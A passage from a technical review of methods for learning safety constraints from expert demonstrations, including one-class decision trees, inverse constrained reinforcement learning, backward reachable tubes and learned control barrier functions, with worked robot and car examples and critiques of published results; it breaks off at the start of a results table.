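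A position limit of −3 is a very simple constraint, and the benchmark scores policies rather than constraints. Peng and Billard instead tested curved obstacles and measured the overlap between learned and true regions. Other researchers extended the treatment of uncertainty. UAICRL distinguishes uncertainty due to chance in the environment from uncertainty due to a lack of data, and MMICRL allows for groups of experts who obey different constraints.

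### Human demonstrations and harder tasks

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* returned to human demonstrators. Its method, SafeQIL, does not try to recover a constraint. A network estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the learner's reward is a mixture of the task reward, with weight φ(s), and the penalty ln φ(s), with weight 1 − φ(s). For an unfamiliar state, the estimated future reward of a similar demonstrated state serves as a ceiling. (The published formula picks the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. Presumably it should be the highest.)

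The method is proven to keep unfamiliar states below the ceiling only if the learner classifies each state as either safe or unsafe. The practical algorithm uses probabilities instead, so this guarantee may not hold.

People used a keyboard to steer and recorded 40 safe trajectories for each of four simulated tasks. The table shows the average reward, then the average safety cost. For the trained agents, these are averages over three random seeds.

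| Task | Human demonstrator | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 and 0 | 27.5 and 49 | 21.9 and 63 | 5.3 and 34 |
| Circle between boundaries | 24.3 and 0 | 58.8 and 392 | 26.3 and 5 | 27.1 and 29 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 and 0 | 19.5 and 299 | −14.1 and 35 | −3.8 and 70 |
| Push a box with a car | 7.5 and 0 | 1.5 and 245 | −9.1 and 56 | −0.6 and 57 |

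SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task compared with training without a constraint, and its average cost was lower than MECL's on all four. VICRL was safer in the circle and button tasks, but its rewards in the two car tasks were much lower. None of the methods performed nearly as well as the people, who had no safety costs and earned higher rewards than SafeQIL on three of the tasks.

In the goal task, removing SafeQIL's ceiling lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 but raised the standard deviation across the three seeds from 3 to 14. The ceiling may make training more consistent, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes the average policy safer.

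### Rewards, simulators and unsafe exploration

All these methods need the task reward, and Peng and Billard add that it must not already penalize violations of the unknown constraint. As with the likelihood methods, a preference that the reward omits can be mistaken for a constraint.

MECL, the game and positive-unlabelled learning don't need equations for the dynamics, but their training loop has to run policies in a simulator or in the world. The settings Kim and colleagues list for the position task amount to 10 million steps of practice. Many of these steps are meant to be unsafe, because the learner locates the constraint by violating it and comparing its behaviour with the expert's. SafeQIL also explores while it learns. Unsafe exploration does no harm in a simulator, but a delivery robot learning in a real town would have to drive through the closed market before learning to avoid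 it.

The simulator also has to be accurate, because if it allows shortcuts that are impossible in reality, the network will mark them as forbidden. A constraint learned with one robot may not suit another, because the network can also mark states as forbidden when that robot could no longer avoid a violation from them.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* suggested learning from logged data as future work, for settings such as industrial plants where even a simulator is hard to build. Quan and colleagues did this in 2024 with ICSDICE, the offline method that Zhang and colleagues later used for comparison. ICSDICE reweights a fixed set of recordings, without running new policies, to estimate which states and actions a policy would visit if it earned more reward than the expert. It infers the constraint from the difference between these visits and the expert's.

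The learner then breaks no rules during training, but the recordings must already include unsafe behaviour. If no recorded robot crossed the market square, no choice of weights can produce a crossing, and the learner has nothing to contrast with the expert's detour.

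## Decision trees and other one-class models

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes safe behaviour with a decision tree, whose branches are limits on named features such as speed or distance. A person can therefore read the learned rule from the tree, which isn't possible with a neural network's weights. The tree is a one-class classifier, so it learns only from safe examples and treats everything unlike them as outside the safe set. Building it requires recorded steps and a list of features, but no reward, simulator or model of the dynamics.

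### How the tree draws its boxes

An ordinary decision tree divides the whole space among two or more classes. Itani, Lecron and Fortemps (2018), in *A One-Class Classification Decision Tree Based on Kernel Density Estimation*, designed one that encloses the examples of a single class in boxes and leaves the rest of the space to outliers. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, estimate how densely the recorded values lie along its axis.
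2. Cut away the values where the density is below a small fraction of its peak, such as 5 per cent. If the density dips deeply between two peaks in a remaining interval, divide the interval there.
3. Drop intervals that contain very few examples, and shrink the others to the outermost examples in them.
4. Split on the feature whose intervals fit the data most tightly, then repeat the process inside each interval.

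The density estimate places a small bell curve on every recorded value and adds the curves up. For n values xᵢ, the density at z is

f(z) = (1/(nh)) Σ K((z − xᵢ)/h),

where K is the standard bell curve and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. Itani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for h, which makes the curves narrower as the number of examples grows.

To compare features, the algorithm adds as many imaginary outliers as there are examples, spread evenly over the current box. An interval with n examples and m imaginary outliers scores nm/(n + m), and the tree splits on the feature with the lowest total. Suppose the delivery robot's recordings contain 1,000 steps. The speed is between 4 and 6 km/h in 600 of them, between 18 and 20 in 390, and about 12 in the other 10, as the robot speeds up or slows down. The density at 12 is below 5 per cent of the peak, so the tree keeps only the two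 outer intervals. Each covers an eighth of the range and gets 125 imaginary outliers. The total score, including the discarded middle interval, is about 208. A feature whose values fill their whole range evenly would score 500, so the tree splits on speed.

The robot may now drive at 5 km/h or 19 km/h but not at 12, even though it passes through 12 when changing between them. The ten recorded steps at that speed were safe, but the tree excludes them because they were rare. Baert and colleagues consider this a strength because the same filter removes occasional unsafe steps from human demonstrations. A single reckless operator can enlarge a convex hull, whereas the tree would exclude a few reckless steps that lie apart from the rest. But it can't distinguish a rare mistake from a rare but necessary manoeuvre, such as emergency braking.

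### From boxes to a formula

Baert and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that moves across a square from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9). The features are its coordinates, x and y. A forbidden rectangle blocks the direct route, and three expert trajectories go around it. The tree first splits x into two intervals, 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.9. The experts' y stays between 0.1 and 0.3 in the first interval and between 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The safe set of states is therefore a low, wide box joined to a tall, narrow one.

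Everything outside the boxes is forbidden, and the learner can read it off the tree as a list of rules:

- x is below 0.1 or above 0.9;
- x is between 0.1 and 0.7, and y is below 0.1 or above 0.3;
- x is between 0.7 and 0.9, and y is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Written out, this is a formula in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several conditions, each of which is an "and" of simple comparisons. The learner also adds rules against any feature value below the lowest or above the highest in the recordings. A step costs 1 if it meets any of the forbidding conditions and 0 otherwise, so a standard constrained solver can use the formula as a cost function. (The general definition of the formula contains a slip. It marks a point as unsafe if it is outside any one of a node's intervals, which would forbid nearly everything once there are two. It should require the point to be outside all of them,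 as the worked example does.)

Deeper trees give longer rules. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) notes that for an ordinary tree of depth k, both the classifier and its complement can be written with at most k comparisons per condition. In a one-class tree, each interval along a path has two ends, so a rule at depth k can need 2k − 1 comparisons, which is three in the navigation example and seven at depth four.

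### Pruning by temptation

Most of the rules in the navigation example are unrelated to the obstacle and exist because the experts never went to the far edges of the square. To remove such rules, Baert and colleagues train an agent on the task with the whole formula as its cost and record how often it breaks each rule. They drop any rule that the agent breaks in less than a set share of the checks. The rules they print for their experiments are those left after pruning at a threshold of 0.001. In the navigation example, the one remaining rule forbids y above 0.3 while x is between 0.1 and 0.7. The two boxes cover 28 per cent of a unit square, and after pruning the agent may use 58 per cent of it.

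Pruning relies on the same inference that Chou and colleagues make, which is that rewarding behaviour is dangerous if the experts avoided it. If an agent trained on the reward keeps breaking a rule, that rule probably forbids such behaviour. Pruning therefore requires a reward to train on and an expert who was good at the task, while the tree itself requires neither.

It can also remove real constraints. If no current delivery needs the closed back lane, the robot never tries it and the rule is removed. The length of training also matters, because the agent is learning to obey the rules while the learner counts violations. Suppose the agent breaks a rule 5,000 times at first and never again. After 2 million checks, the share of violations is 0.0025 and the rule stays, but after 10 million the share is 0.0005 and the rule is removed because the agent learned to obey it.

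### Why the boxes do not inherit the hull's guarantee

Baert and colleagues present their tree as building on the finding of Lindner and colleagues that safe feature expectations form a convex set. They state that the tree also defines a convex set, because boxes are convex and unions preserve convexity. However, unions of convex sets are often not convex, although intersections are. In their own example, (0.2, 0.2) is in one box and (0.8, 0.8) is in the other, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is in neither and also violates the only rule that remains after pruning.

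This is an advantage for avoiding obstacles, because any convex set containing both boxes would also contain (0.5, 0.5) and so could not exclude an obstacle there. However, the tree lacks the hull's guarantee, even if its boxes form a convex set, because the hull contains averages over whole policies while the boxes contain single steps. An agent that spends half its time at (0.2, 0.2) and half at (0.8, 0.8) has average features of (0.5, 0.5) without ever going near that point, so its average can be safe even if a step at (0.5, 0.5) is forbidden.

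The delivery robot example shows the opposite failure. The robot's operators sometimes drive fast inside the pedestrian zone, which is allowed as long as the total cost stays within the budget of 5. All four combinations of zone and speed therefore appear in safe recordings. If each is common enough to pass the density filter, the boxes contain all four and the formula forbids nothing. It would then allow a policy that drives fast in the zone at every step, at an expected cost of 20. Like any list of forbidden states, the tree can't represent a positive budget.

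The unpruned formula can still guarantee that the agent satisfies hard constraints if each true rule limits one feature, such as a top speed or a minimum distance, and no recorded step breaks any of them. The safe steps then form a box, and the added rules about minimum and maximum values keep the agent inside it by restricting every feature to its recorded range. The formula is therefore an inner approximation of the safe set of states. Pruning can remove the added rules, in which case the guarantee may no longer hold.

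With other shapes, even the full formula can permit dangerous steps. The operator who drove around the closed market passed through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0). Neither coordinate has a gap, so a tree fitted to this one recording produces a single box from 0 to 4 blocks east and 0 to 2 blocks north. That box includes (2, 1), in the middle of the closed market. The tree excludes a forbidden region only if the region leaves a gap in the data along one feature at a time.

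### Simulated hazards and German motorways

The main experiments use Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must avoid hazards. One robot, the point, turns and moves forwards or backwards, and the other, the car, has two driven wheels. The robots either drive to a goal or push a box to it. The 20 features are the robot's acceleration and velocity along two axes and the readings of 16 sensors, which rise towards 1 as a hazard gets closer. The experts are agents that Baert and colleagues trained with the true constraints.

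Over 10 random seeds, agents trained with the learned formulas came close to the experts' reward and cost on both tasks. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, based on maximum causal entropy, failed to find a satisfactory policy. The researchers attribute this to the environments being much more complex than those the method was designed for. That method was the only other constraint-learning method tested, so the result does not show how the tree compares with the neural classifiers in general.

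The formula for the point robot's goal task begins with simple limits on acceleration, velocity and the sensor readings. Later rules are harder to interpret. One forbids a reading above 0.78 on sensor 8 if sensor 0 reads between 0.22 and 0.88, sensor 7 reads at most 0.27 and sensor 6 reads at most 0.31. A person can check whether a step breaks this rule, but can hardly judge whether the rule is right.

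Deeper trees produced stricter formulas, with lower costs but sometimes lower rewards, because the boxes fitted the demonstrations too closely. Baert and colleagues chose the best depth for each environment. Someone who doesn't know the true constraint would have to choose a depth without measuring the true cost.

They also trained agents on highD, a collection of vehicle trajectories recorded on German motorways. The features were the car's speed in two directions and its distances to six neighbouring vehicles and to the road edges. Agents with the learned rules left the road less often, collided less often and earned more reward than agents without constraints. Agents with the learned rules also did better than agents with a hand-designed reward that penalised leaving the road and colliding. Nobody knows the recorded drivers' true constraints, so these accident rates can't show whether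 the individual rules are correct.

The rules require the car to drive at between 20.67 and 47.47 metres per second (about 74 to 171 km/h) and to keep at least 18.83 metres from the vehicles ahead and behind in its lane. The lower speed limit presumably reflects recordings of flowing traffic, and a car that brakes for a queue would break it. The published formula also never combines forward speed with the distance to the car ahead, so a car could drive 19 metres behind another at 171 km/h, a distance it covers in 0.4 seconds. Human drivers adjust their distance to their speed, but a tree that searches for gaps in one feature at a time can easily miss a relation between two.

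Baert and colleagues themselves question the last rule on the list. Under this rule, a car in the right lane should move left if the nearest cars in the left lane are far away. A car alone on the motorway, with every distance sensor at its maximum of 500, would break the rule by staying in the right lane.

### Moving the rules to another robot or task

A readable rule would be especially useful if it also applied to other robots and tasks, so Baert and colleagues trained each agent with formulas learned from every combination of robot and task. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average true cost.

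| Rules learned from | Point, goal | Point, push | Car, goal | Car, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 13.9 and 27.9 | 0.6 and 54.5 | 4.9 and 35.1 | 0.7 and 47.4 |
| Point, push | 0.5 and 4.5 | 0.6 and 26.2 | 0.1 and 6.5 | 0.4 and 18.7 |
| Car, goal | 12.2 and 41.0 | 0.9 and 50.3 | 15.1 and 33.7 | 0.7 and 48.7 |
| Car, push | 0.1 and 13.9 | 0.5 and 25.7 | 0.3 and 14.4 | 0.5 and 24.6 |

When the point robot drove to a goal under the car's rules for the same task, it kept most of its reward, but its cost rose by almost half. The car lost two thirds of its reward under the point robot's rules. One possible reason is that the rules include limits on velocity and acceleration, which describe how the demonstrating robot moved rather than where the hazards were.

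Rules from the pushing task lowered the point robot's cost on the goal task from 27.9 to 4.5, but only because the robot hardly did the task any more. Per unit of reward, the cost rose from 2 to 9. Rules from the goal task roughly doubled the cost on the pushing task. Baert and colleagues conclude that the pushing demonstrations produce rules that are too strict for driving to a goal, and that the goal demonstrations produce rules that are too lenient for pushing. Both tasks require avoiding the hazards, so the difference must come from what else the experts did or avoided.

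They also write that each agent does best with rules from its own robot and task. This is true of reward on the two goal tasks. But on the pushing tasks, the other robot's rules gave the lowest costs, though the difference is negligible for the point robot. No set of rules gave a pushing reward above 0.9, and the experts themselves performed poorly, so the pushing results are weak evidence about which rules are better.

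### Other ways to enclose safe examples

The simplest alternative to a tree is to estimate the density over all features together and reject any point where it is too low. Itani and colleagues call this intuitive but say it loses accuracy and readability in high dimensions. Accuracy suffers because the density under each bell curve shrinks with every feature in which a point differs from the example. A point one bandwidth away along a single feature still gets 61 per cent of the example's peak density, but a point one bandwidth away along each of 20 features gets e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. With that many features, an ordinary new step can look like an outlier. The tree avoids this problem by examining one feature at a time and using only those that separate the data well, but this also means it can miss relations between features.

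A one-class support vector machine finds the plane that separates the examples from the origin with the widest margin, usually after a transformation that allows a curved boundary. A closely related method encloses the examples in the smallest sphere. In the navigation example, without a transformation, the smallest circle around both boxes would contain the entire space between them, including the obstacle. A curved boundary can fit more closely, but it depends on all the features at once and can't be described briefly in words.

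| Model | Many features | What a person can read | Gaps in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density threshold | needs far more data | a picture, in two or three dimensions | forbids any sparsely visited place |
| Support vector machine or sphere | uses all of them at once | little | may enclose a gap or exclude it, depending on its settings |
| One-class tree | selects a few | limits on named features, if the tree is shallow | forbids gaps along one feature and fills in the others |

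Itani and colleagues compared their tree with a support vector machine, with a method that fits several spheres, and with isolation forests, which use random splits to find points that are easy to separate from the rest. In one test they added evenly spread outliers to standard datasets. On radar data with 34 features and 15 per cent added outliers, 98 per cent of the points the tree accepted were genuine, and it accepted every genuine point. The support vector machine's figures were 82 and 92 per cent.

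Evenly spread outliers favor the tree, though, because its splitting score assumes them. A second test took outliers from another class in the same dataset, which is closer to the safety problem because forbidden states often lie right next to safe ones. On credit data with 15 outliers for every 100 genuine records, the tree accepted about 20 outliers for every 100 genuine records in the test portion, so it rejected almost none. It still had the best overall score of the four methods, because that score gives equal weight to accepting genuine points and rejecting outliers. A safety application would have to give much more weight to rejecting outliers.

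If safety matters more than coverage, a learner can enclose each example separately. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) places a small ball around every safe data point and labels a ring around all the balls as unsafe, to keep the learned set inside the true one. This avoids large boxes that include the unknown space between examples, provided the balls are small enough to contain only safe points. But the number of balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of features.

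### Rules about the order of events

None of these models takes past states into account. If a robot must stay out of a blue area until it has visited a green one, the same blue position is forbidden before that visit and allowed after it, and a box around positions can't represent this difference. Baert and colleagues suggest temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", as a direction for future work.

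Cho, Jang and Park (2025) learn constraints of this kind in *ILCL*. They group the one-class tree with earlier logical methods that mostly produce simple rules that must hold at all times, such as "x is always below 3". Their method adapts Kim and colleagues' game, replacing the neural constraint with a formula. One player generates formulas with a genetic algorithm, which swaps and alters parts of them, and keeps those that reject the most trajectories from earlier policies. The other trains a new policy under the best formula so far. Because the policies are trained to maximise reward, the formulas focus on high-reward behaviour from the start, whereas Baert and colleagues achieve this only afterwards by pruning.

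Unlike the tree, the method requires the task reward and repeated training. A formula scores zero if even one expert trajectory violates it, so a single bad recording can eliminate the correct formula. The search also grows quickly with the number of features. With d features, there are 6d + 8d² elementary formulas to start from, or 4,004 for the 22 features of one robot task, so Cho and colleagues build them from only some of the features.

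In one simulated task, an agent always had to stay more than 0.2 from red areas. It also had to stay more than 0.25 from blue areas until it came within 0.08 of a green one. The learned formula had nearly the same structure, with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. In a new environment, 1.3 per cent of the trajectories that satisfied the learned formula broke the true rule. The figure was 18.5 per cent for a task that required visiting three areas in a fixed order.

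These figures measure only the formula. Trained policies did not always obey their formulas, and when inserting a peg into a tilted hole, 63.3 per cent of runs at new angles violated the true constraint at some point. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to counting a run as failed if it violates the constraint at even one time step, and partly to the solver, which accepts small violations in exchange for reward. The violations were small on average, and almost all the competing methods broke the constraints in more than 85 per cent of runs in new environments. A real robot arm also learned to insert pegs at three new angles, after four hours of further training for each.

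To train a policy under a formula with memory, Cho and colleagues add a record of the formula's progress to the state, such as whether the agent has already reached green. A one-class tree could use the same record as a feature and draw separate boxes for before and after the event. But someone would have to know in advance which events to record, and finding them is a large part of what the genetic search does.

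Other recent work obtains readable rules by using more structure or more labels. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) learns pairs of conditions and expected actions, such as what to do when approaching a stop sign. It learns only from correct driving and uses regularisation to compensate for the lack of bad examples. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fills in a given template for a temporal formula using trajectories that people label as safe or unsafe. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write readable code that explains expert trajectories. This code describes a reward, so it would face the same difficulties as any penalty that has to replace a budget.

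Trees can also explain a safe set derived from a model of the environment instead of demonstrations. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a known decision process, computes each state's risk over a fixed number of future steps, and fits a tree that reproduces the risk categories without error. Such a tree can identify a state that is harmless in itself but likely to lead to an unsafe one, whereas a tree fitted to demonstrations can only mark that state as unfamiliar.

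## Forbidden states and states from which failure is unavoidable

Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s. If its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop, so a crash is certain even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. A learner that infers a safe set of states from careful drivers will mark this state as unsafe. It isn't obvious whether the state is unsafe because somebody forbade it or because the car can't brake in time.

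In control engineering, the failure set contains the states in which the constraint has already been broken, which here means the car has reached the wall. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and all states from which the system can no longer avoid entering it. Derajić (2026) works out the tube for this example in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. A car with speed v and maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is in the tube whenever it is closer to the wall than that.

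| Speed towards the wall | Tube with 5 m/s² of braking | Tube with 8 m/s² of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | within 10 m | within 6.25 m |
| 20 m/s | within 40 m | within 25 m |
| 30 m/s | within 90 m | within 56.25 m |

The wall is in the same place for both cars, so they share a failure set, but each has its own tube.

### What safe drivers cannot reveal

Anyone who enters the tube will hit the wall, so drivers who never hit the wall never enter it. Recordings of these drivers in cars with the weaker brakes therefore contain no state at 20 m/s within 40 metres of the wall. Suppose the town also forbids driving at 20 m/s or faster within 30 metres of the wall. The recordings would be the same, because a driver about to break this rule is already certain to crash.

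We can locate the wall from the recordings because drivers can creep right up to it, but we can't tell which of the faster states nearby are themselves forbidden and which are only states from which failure is unavoidable.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. Their Lemma 4.1 shows that an expert maximising some measure of performance has the same optimal policies whether they must avoid only the failure set or the whole tube. A policy that avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, because entering the tube makes failure unavoidable. The converse holds because the tube contains the failure set. The same reasoning applies to any forbidden set that contains the failure set and fits inside the tube, such as the wall plus the 30-metre rule.

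Qadri and colleagues define the tube against the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind, but the proof doesn't account for demonstrations recorded in milder conditions. If the worst tailwind reduced the car's effective braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the tube at 20 m/s would extend to 50 metres from the wall. On a calm day, a driver could start braking at 45 metres and stop safely, so safe recordings could include states in the tube. The lemma holds if there are no disturbances or if the expert always allows for the worst one. The recordings must also be long enough, because one that ends with the car 30 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s contains no crash, even though a crash is unavoidable.

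### How an ideal learner recovers the tube

Theorem 4.2 concerns the game Kim and colleagues introduced between a policy and a constraint. The first round has no constraint, so the learner trains a policy to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, which makes the policy visit every state at least occasionally. The expert maximises the same objective but avoids the failure set, so according to the proof it visits every state outside the tube and none inside.

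The learner then fits the best possible classifier for telling the two sets of visits apart. Its score for a state is

ln(frequency of the learner's visits / frequency of the expert's visits).

If the learner visits the state at 20 m/s and 60 metres twice as often as the expert, the score there is ln 2, about 0.7. If it visits the state at 41 metres 200 times as often, the score is 5.3. At 39 metres the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite. The states with infinite scores make up the tube, so a single round is enough.

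The theorem assumes that the learner solves both optimisation problems exactly and can choose any function of the state as its constraint. Above all, it assumes that the expert visits every recoverable state, which an entropy bonus does not ensure by itself. For example, a car 1 metre from the wall and moving away from it at 20 m/s is in no danger, so it is outside the tube. But if the car can't accelerate at more than 5 m/s², it must have come through the wall to be going that fast. An unconstrained policy will visit this state in a simulator that lets cars pass through walls, but an expert will not, so the classifier gives this harmless state an infinite score. To prevent this, the demonstrations have to start from a wide enough range of states.

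Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who covers the whole safe region is hard to find. They note that using several tasks helps, because the learner can combine the visits of all the experts, so only one of them needs to visit a given state. Finite data will still leave gaps. A classifier that fitted the data perfectly would mark the tube as unsafe, along with every recoverable state that no expert visited. A real network also smooths between examples, so it may mark a strip just inside the tube as safe. The learned set can therefore be too large in some places and too small in others.

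The result also does not apply to every method of learning constraints. Chou and colleagues certify a state as unsafe only if every constraint consistent with the data forbids it. Under their assumptions, the true failure set is one of those constraints, so the certified states belong to the failure set itself and not just to the tube. Those states stay forbidden for any vehicle. However, a fast car may still be unable to stop from a position that the method certifies as safe.

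### Two simulated cars

To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that has to drive from a start to a goal without touching a circle of radius 1. The car's state is its position and heading. Its nominal forward speed is 0.6, which the controller can raise or lower, and a disturbance can push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

The experiment used two versions of the car. The agile one can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. Both limits are 0.7 for the other car. The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, but the other can reverse at only 0.1, which is much too slow to back away from the circle against the disturbance.

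For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained experts with access to the circle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They ran the multi-task game for five rounds on each set. A network with outputs between −1 and 1 cannot return an infinite score, so they counted a state as unsafe if the network's output for it was above 0.6. For comparison, they computed the true tubes with a standard solver on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 cells.

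The less agile car had both the larger tube and the larger learned unsafe set. Qadri and colleagues report that the learned sets resemble the true tubes, and they attribute the errors to states that the experts rarely visited. Each extra task would have required training another policy from scratch in every round.

The evidence is mostly visual. One plot gives accuracy, precision and recall over three random seeds. Its caption describes a comparison with the failure set, but the text uses the scores as evidence of a match with the tube. The distinction hardly matters for the agile car, which can escape from almost anywhere outside the circle, so its tube is barely larger than the circle. Qadri and colleagues think this is why earlier work, which often used agile robots, gave the impression that learners recover the failure set.

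### Moving the learned set to another vehicle

The point (4, 1) in the hull of feature expectations has the same cost on ice as on a dry road, but whether failure is unavoidable from a state in a learned tube depends on the car's dynamics. Suppose a tube learned for a car with 5 m/s² of braking is installed in a car with 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the second car could keep its speed until 25 metres from the wall, but under the learned constraint it must start braking at 40 metres. It then takes 4 seconds to cover those 40 metres instead of 3.25. If it starts at 20 m/s and 30 metres away, no permitted policy exists, although it could stop with 5 metres to spare.

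The learned set errs in the opposite direction by permitting 20 m/s at 30 metres, where the car with weak brakes is certain to crash. Whether this error causes a crash depends on how the car uses the set. A planner that models the car's real brakes and looks far enough ahead will start braking at 40 metres. Software that only checks whether the current state is in the set will brake too late.

Qadri and colleagues consider only the planner. They correctly conclude that a constraint learned from a perfectly agile vehicle doesn't further restrict a less agile one, because the constraint is just the failure set. They also claim that a constraint learned from a moderately agile vehicle would make a less agile one over-cautious, but this doesn't follow if the first vehicle's tube lies inside the second's, as they assume. For example, a car with weak brakes that starts braking 40 metres away is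 still 10 metres away when it has slowed to 10 m/s, and at that speed the tube of the car with better brakes extends only 6.25 metres. The car with weak brakes never enters the additional forbidden states, so they don't restrict it.

Transfer can also succeed. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* successfully transferred a position limit from the ant to other robots, motivated by the idea that some constraints, such as speed limits, belong to the environment and apply to every vehicle. A position limit may also be a favourable case, because for a slow robot that can stop quickly, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable is only slightly larger than the failure set.

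Qadri and colleagues suggest exploring another approach, learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the learner in the braking example records only the car's position, it finds that safe drivers visit every position up to the wall, so it learns that only the wall is forbidden. Each car's planner can then work out its own braking distance. However, a learner without access to speed could never discover the town's 30-metre rule.

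### Recovering the failure set from several vehicles

Every tube contains the failure set, so the intersection of several vehicles' tubes contains it too. As future work, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each vehicle and keeping only the states that are unsafe under every constraint.

In the braking example, the intersection is the tube of the car with the best brakes, so adding cars with weaker brakes would not shrink it. Shrinking the tube to 1 metre at 20 m/s would require recording a car that brakes at 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration of gravity. The method is more useful when the vehicles have different strengths. If one car brakes well and another steers well, each can avoid failure from some states from which the other cannot, so the intersection is smaller than either tube.

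Data from a second vehicle can also reveal a rule that was hidden by the first vehicle's tube. If the wall were the only constraint in the town, drivers with 8 m/s² of braking would sometimes be travelling at 20 m/s as close as 25 metres from it. If none of them ever travels at that speed within 30 metres of the wall, their braking limit can't explain why.

The intersection is riskier when the sets are learned, because a state is removed if even one network wrongly marks it as safe. If each of five networks independently misses 2 per cent of the failure set, the intersection misses almost 10 per cent. Intersection does help with gaps in the demonstrations, because a harmless state can be removed from the intersection even if only one vehicle visited it.

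### Barrier functions and safety filters

For a single vehicle with fixed dynamics, the tube is more useful than the failure set. The states outside it form the largest set in which the vehicle can remain forever, and a controller can use such a set to correct dangerous commands before it is too late. The usual tool for this is a control barrier function, which assigns a number h to every state. The number is zero or positive in the set that the controller has to stay in and negative outside it. In every state, some permitted command must satisfy

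rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a vehicle that starts inside the set and obeys the condition never leaves.

For the car with 5 m/s² of braking, a suitable function is h = p − v²/10, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If the car brakes at u, the distance p falls at rate v and the speed v falls at rate u, so h changes at rate −v + vu/5. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

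u ≥ 5(1 − h/v).

| Distance at 20 m/s | h | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 | no braking, and the car may speed up by 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | do not speed up |
| 50 m | 10 | brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 | brake at 5 m/s² |

A safety filter passes on the driver's command if it meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does. If the driver brakes at 1 m/s² at 50 metres, the filter increases the braking to 2.5 m/s². For many vehicles the condition is linear in the command, so the filter can find the replacement by solving a small quadratic programme, which it can do many times a second.

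The distance p would not work as a barrier function for this car. It falls at rate v however hard the car is braking at that moment, so the filter cannot satisfy the barrier condition by changing the braking. It does work for a robot that can stop instantly, whose tube is the same as its failure set.

Derajić lists three premises for the filter's guarantee. The function must satisfy the condition with commands the vehicle can carry out, the quadratic programme must have a solution at every moment, and the set where h is at least zero must contain no failure states. Using one vehicle's barrier on another can violate the first premise. Suppose the car with weak brakes uses the other car's function, h = p − v²/16, with the same α. It approaches at 20 m/s and starts to brake at 45 metres, but so gently that by 38 metres it can no longer stop in time. At that point the filter commands braking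 of only about 2 m/s², so nothing appears to be wrong.

### Barriers learned from demonstrations

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, showed how to learn a barrier with a proof of safety when the dynamics are known. They start from the small balls around safe states and the surrounding layer of artificial unsafe points described earlier. The learned function must be clearly positive at the expert's states and satisfy the rate condition there with the expert's actions, and it must be clearly negative at the artificial points.

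Requirements at separate points constrain the states between them only if the function changes slowly. If h is at most −0.1 at every artificial point and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it is negative throughout the layer, provided every state in the layer is less than 0.05 from one of these points. Robey and colleagues checked all their conditions explicitly on a planar problem. They also tested the method on two drones that had to avoid each other, and some of the demonstrations came from people playing a video game. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* extended the approach to vehicles that measure their state with some error, and tested it in a driving simulator with camera images.

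This kind of proof requires dense data and keeps the vehicle close to where the expert went. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* gives up the proof and uses one more piece of knowledge, a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. Where the expert departs from what this controller would have done, safety is the likely reason. The method, called ICL-CBF, repeats these steps:

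1. Run the reference controller with the current filter, and train a constraint network to output 1 on the resulting states and −1 on the expert's.
2. Run the reference controller without the filter, and label each state as unsafe if the constraint network's output is at least δ.
3. Train a second network as the barrier. It should be positive on the safe states, negative on the unsafe ones, and satisfy the rate condition on recorded moves between safe states.

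The value of δ determines how much more often the controller must visit a state than the expert does before the state counts as unsafe. With equal amounts of data and a perfect fit, the controller must visit it four times as often when δ = 0.6 and slightly less than twice as often when δ = 0.3. The experiments used values from 0.3 to 0.6, and the results depended heavily on the choice. The paper recommends trying several values on validation data, but if this involves counting collisions, somebody must already know the failure set.

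The tests covered four simulated systems. The table gives the percentage of runs that entered the failure set, then the percentage that reached the goal. The last column is for a barrier trained the same way but with true safety labels.

| System | Robust output barrier | ICL-CBF | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
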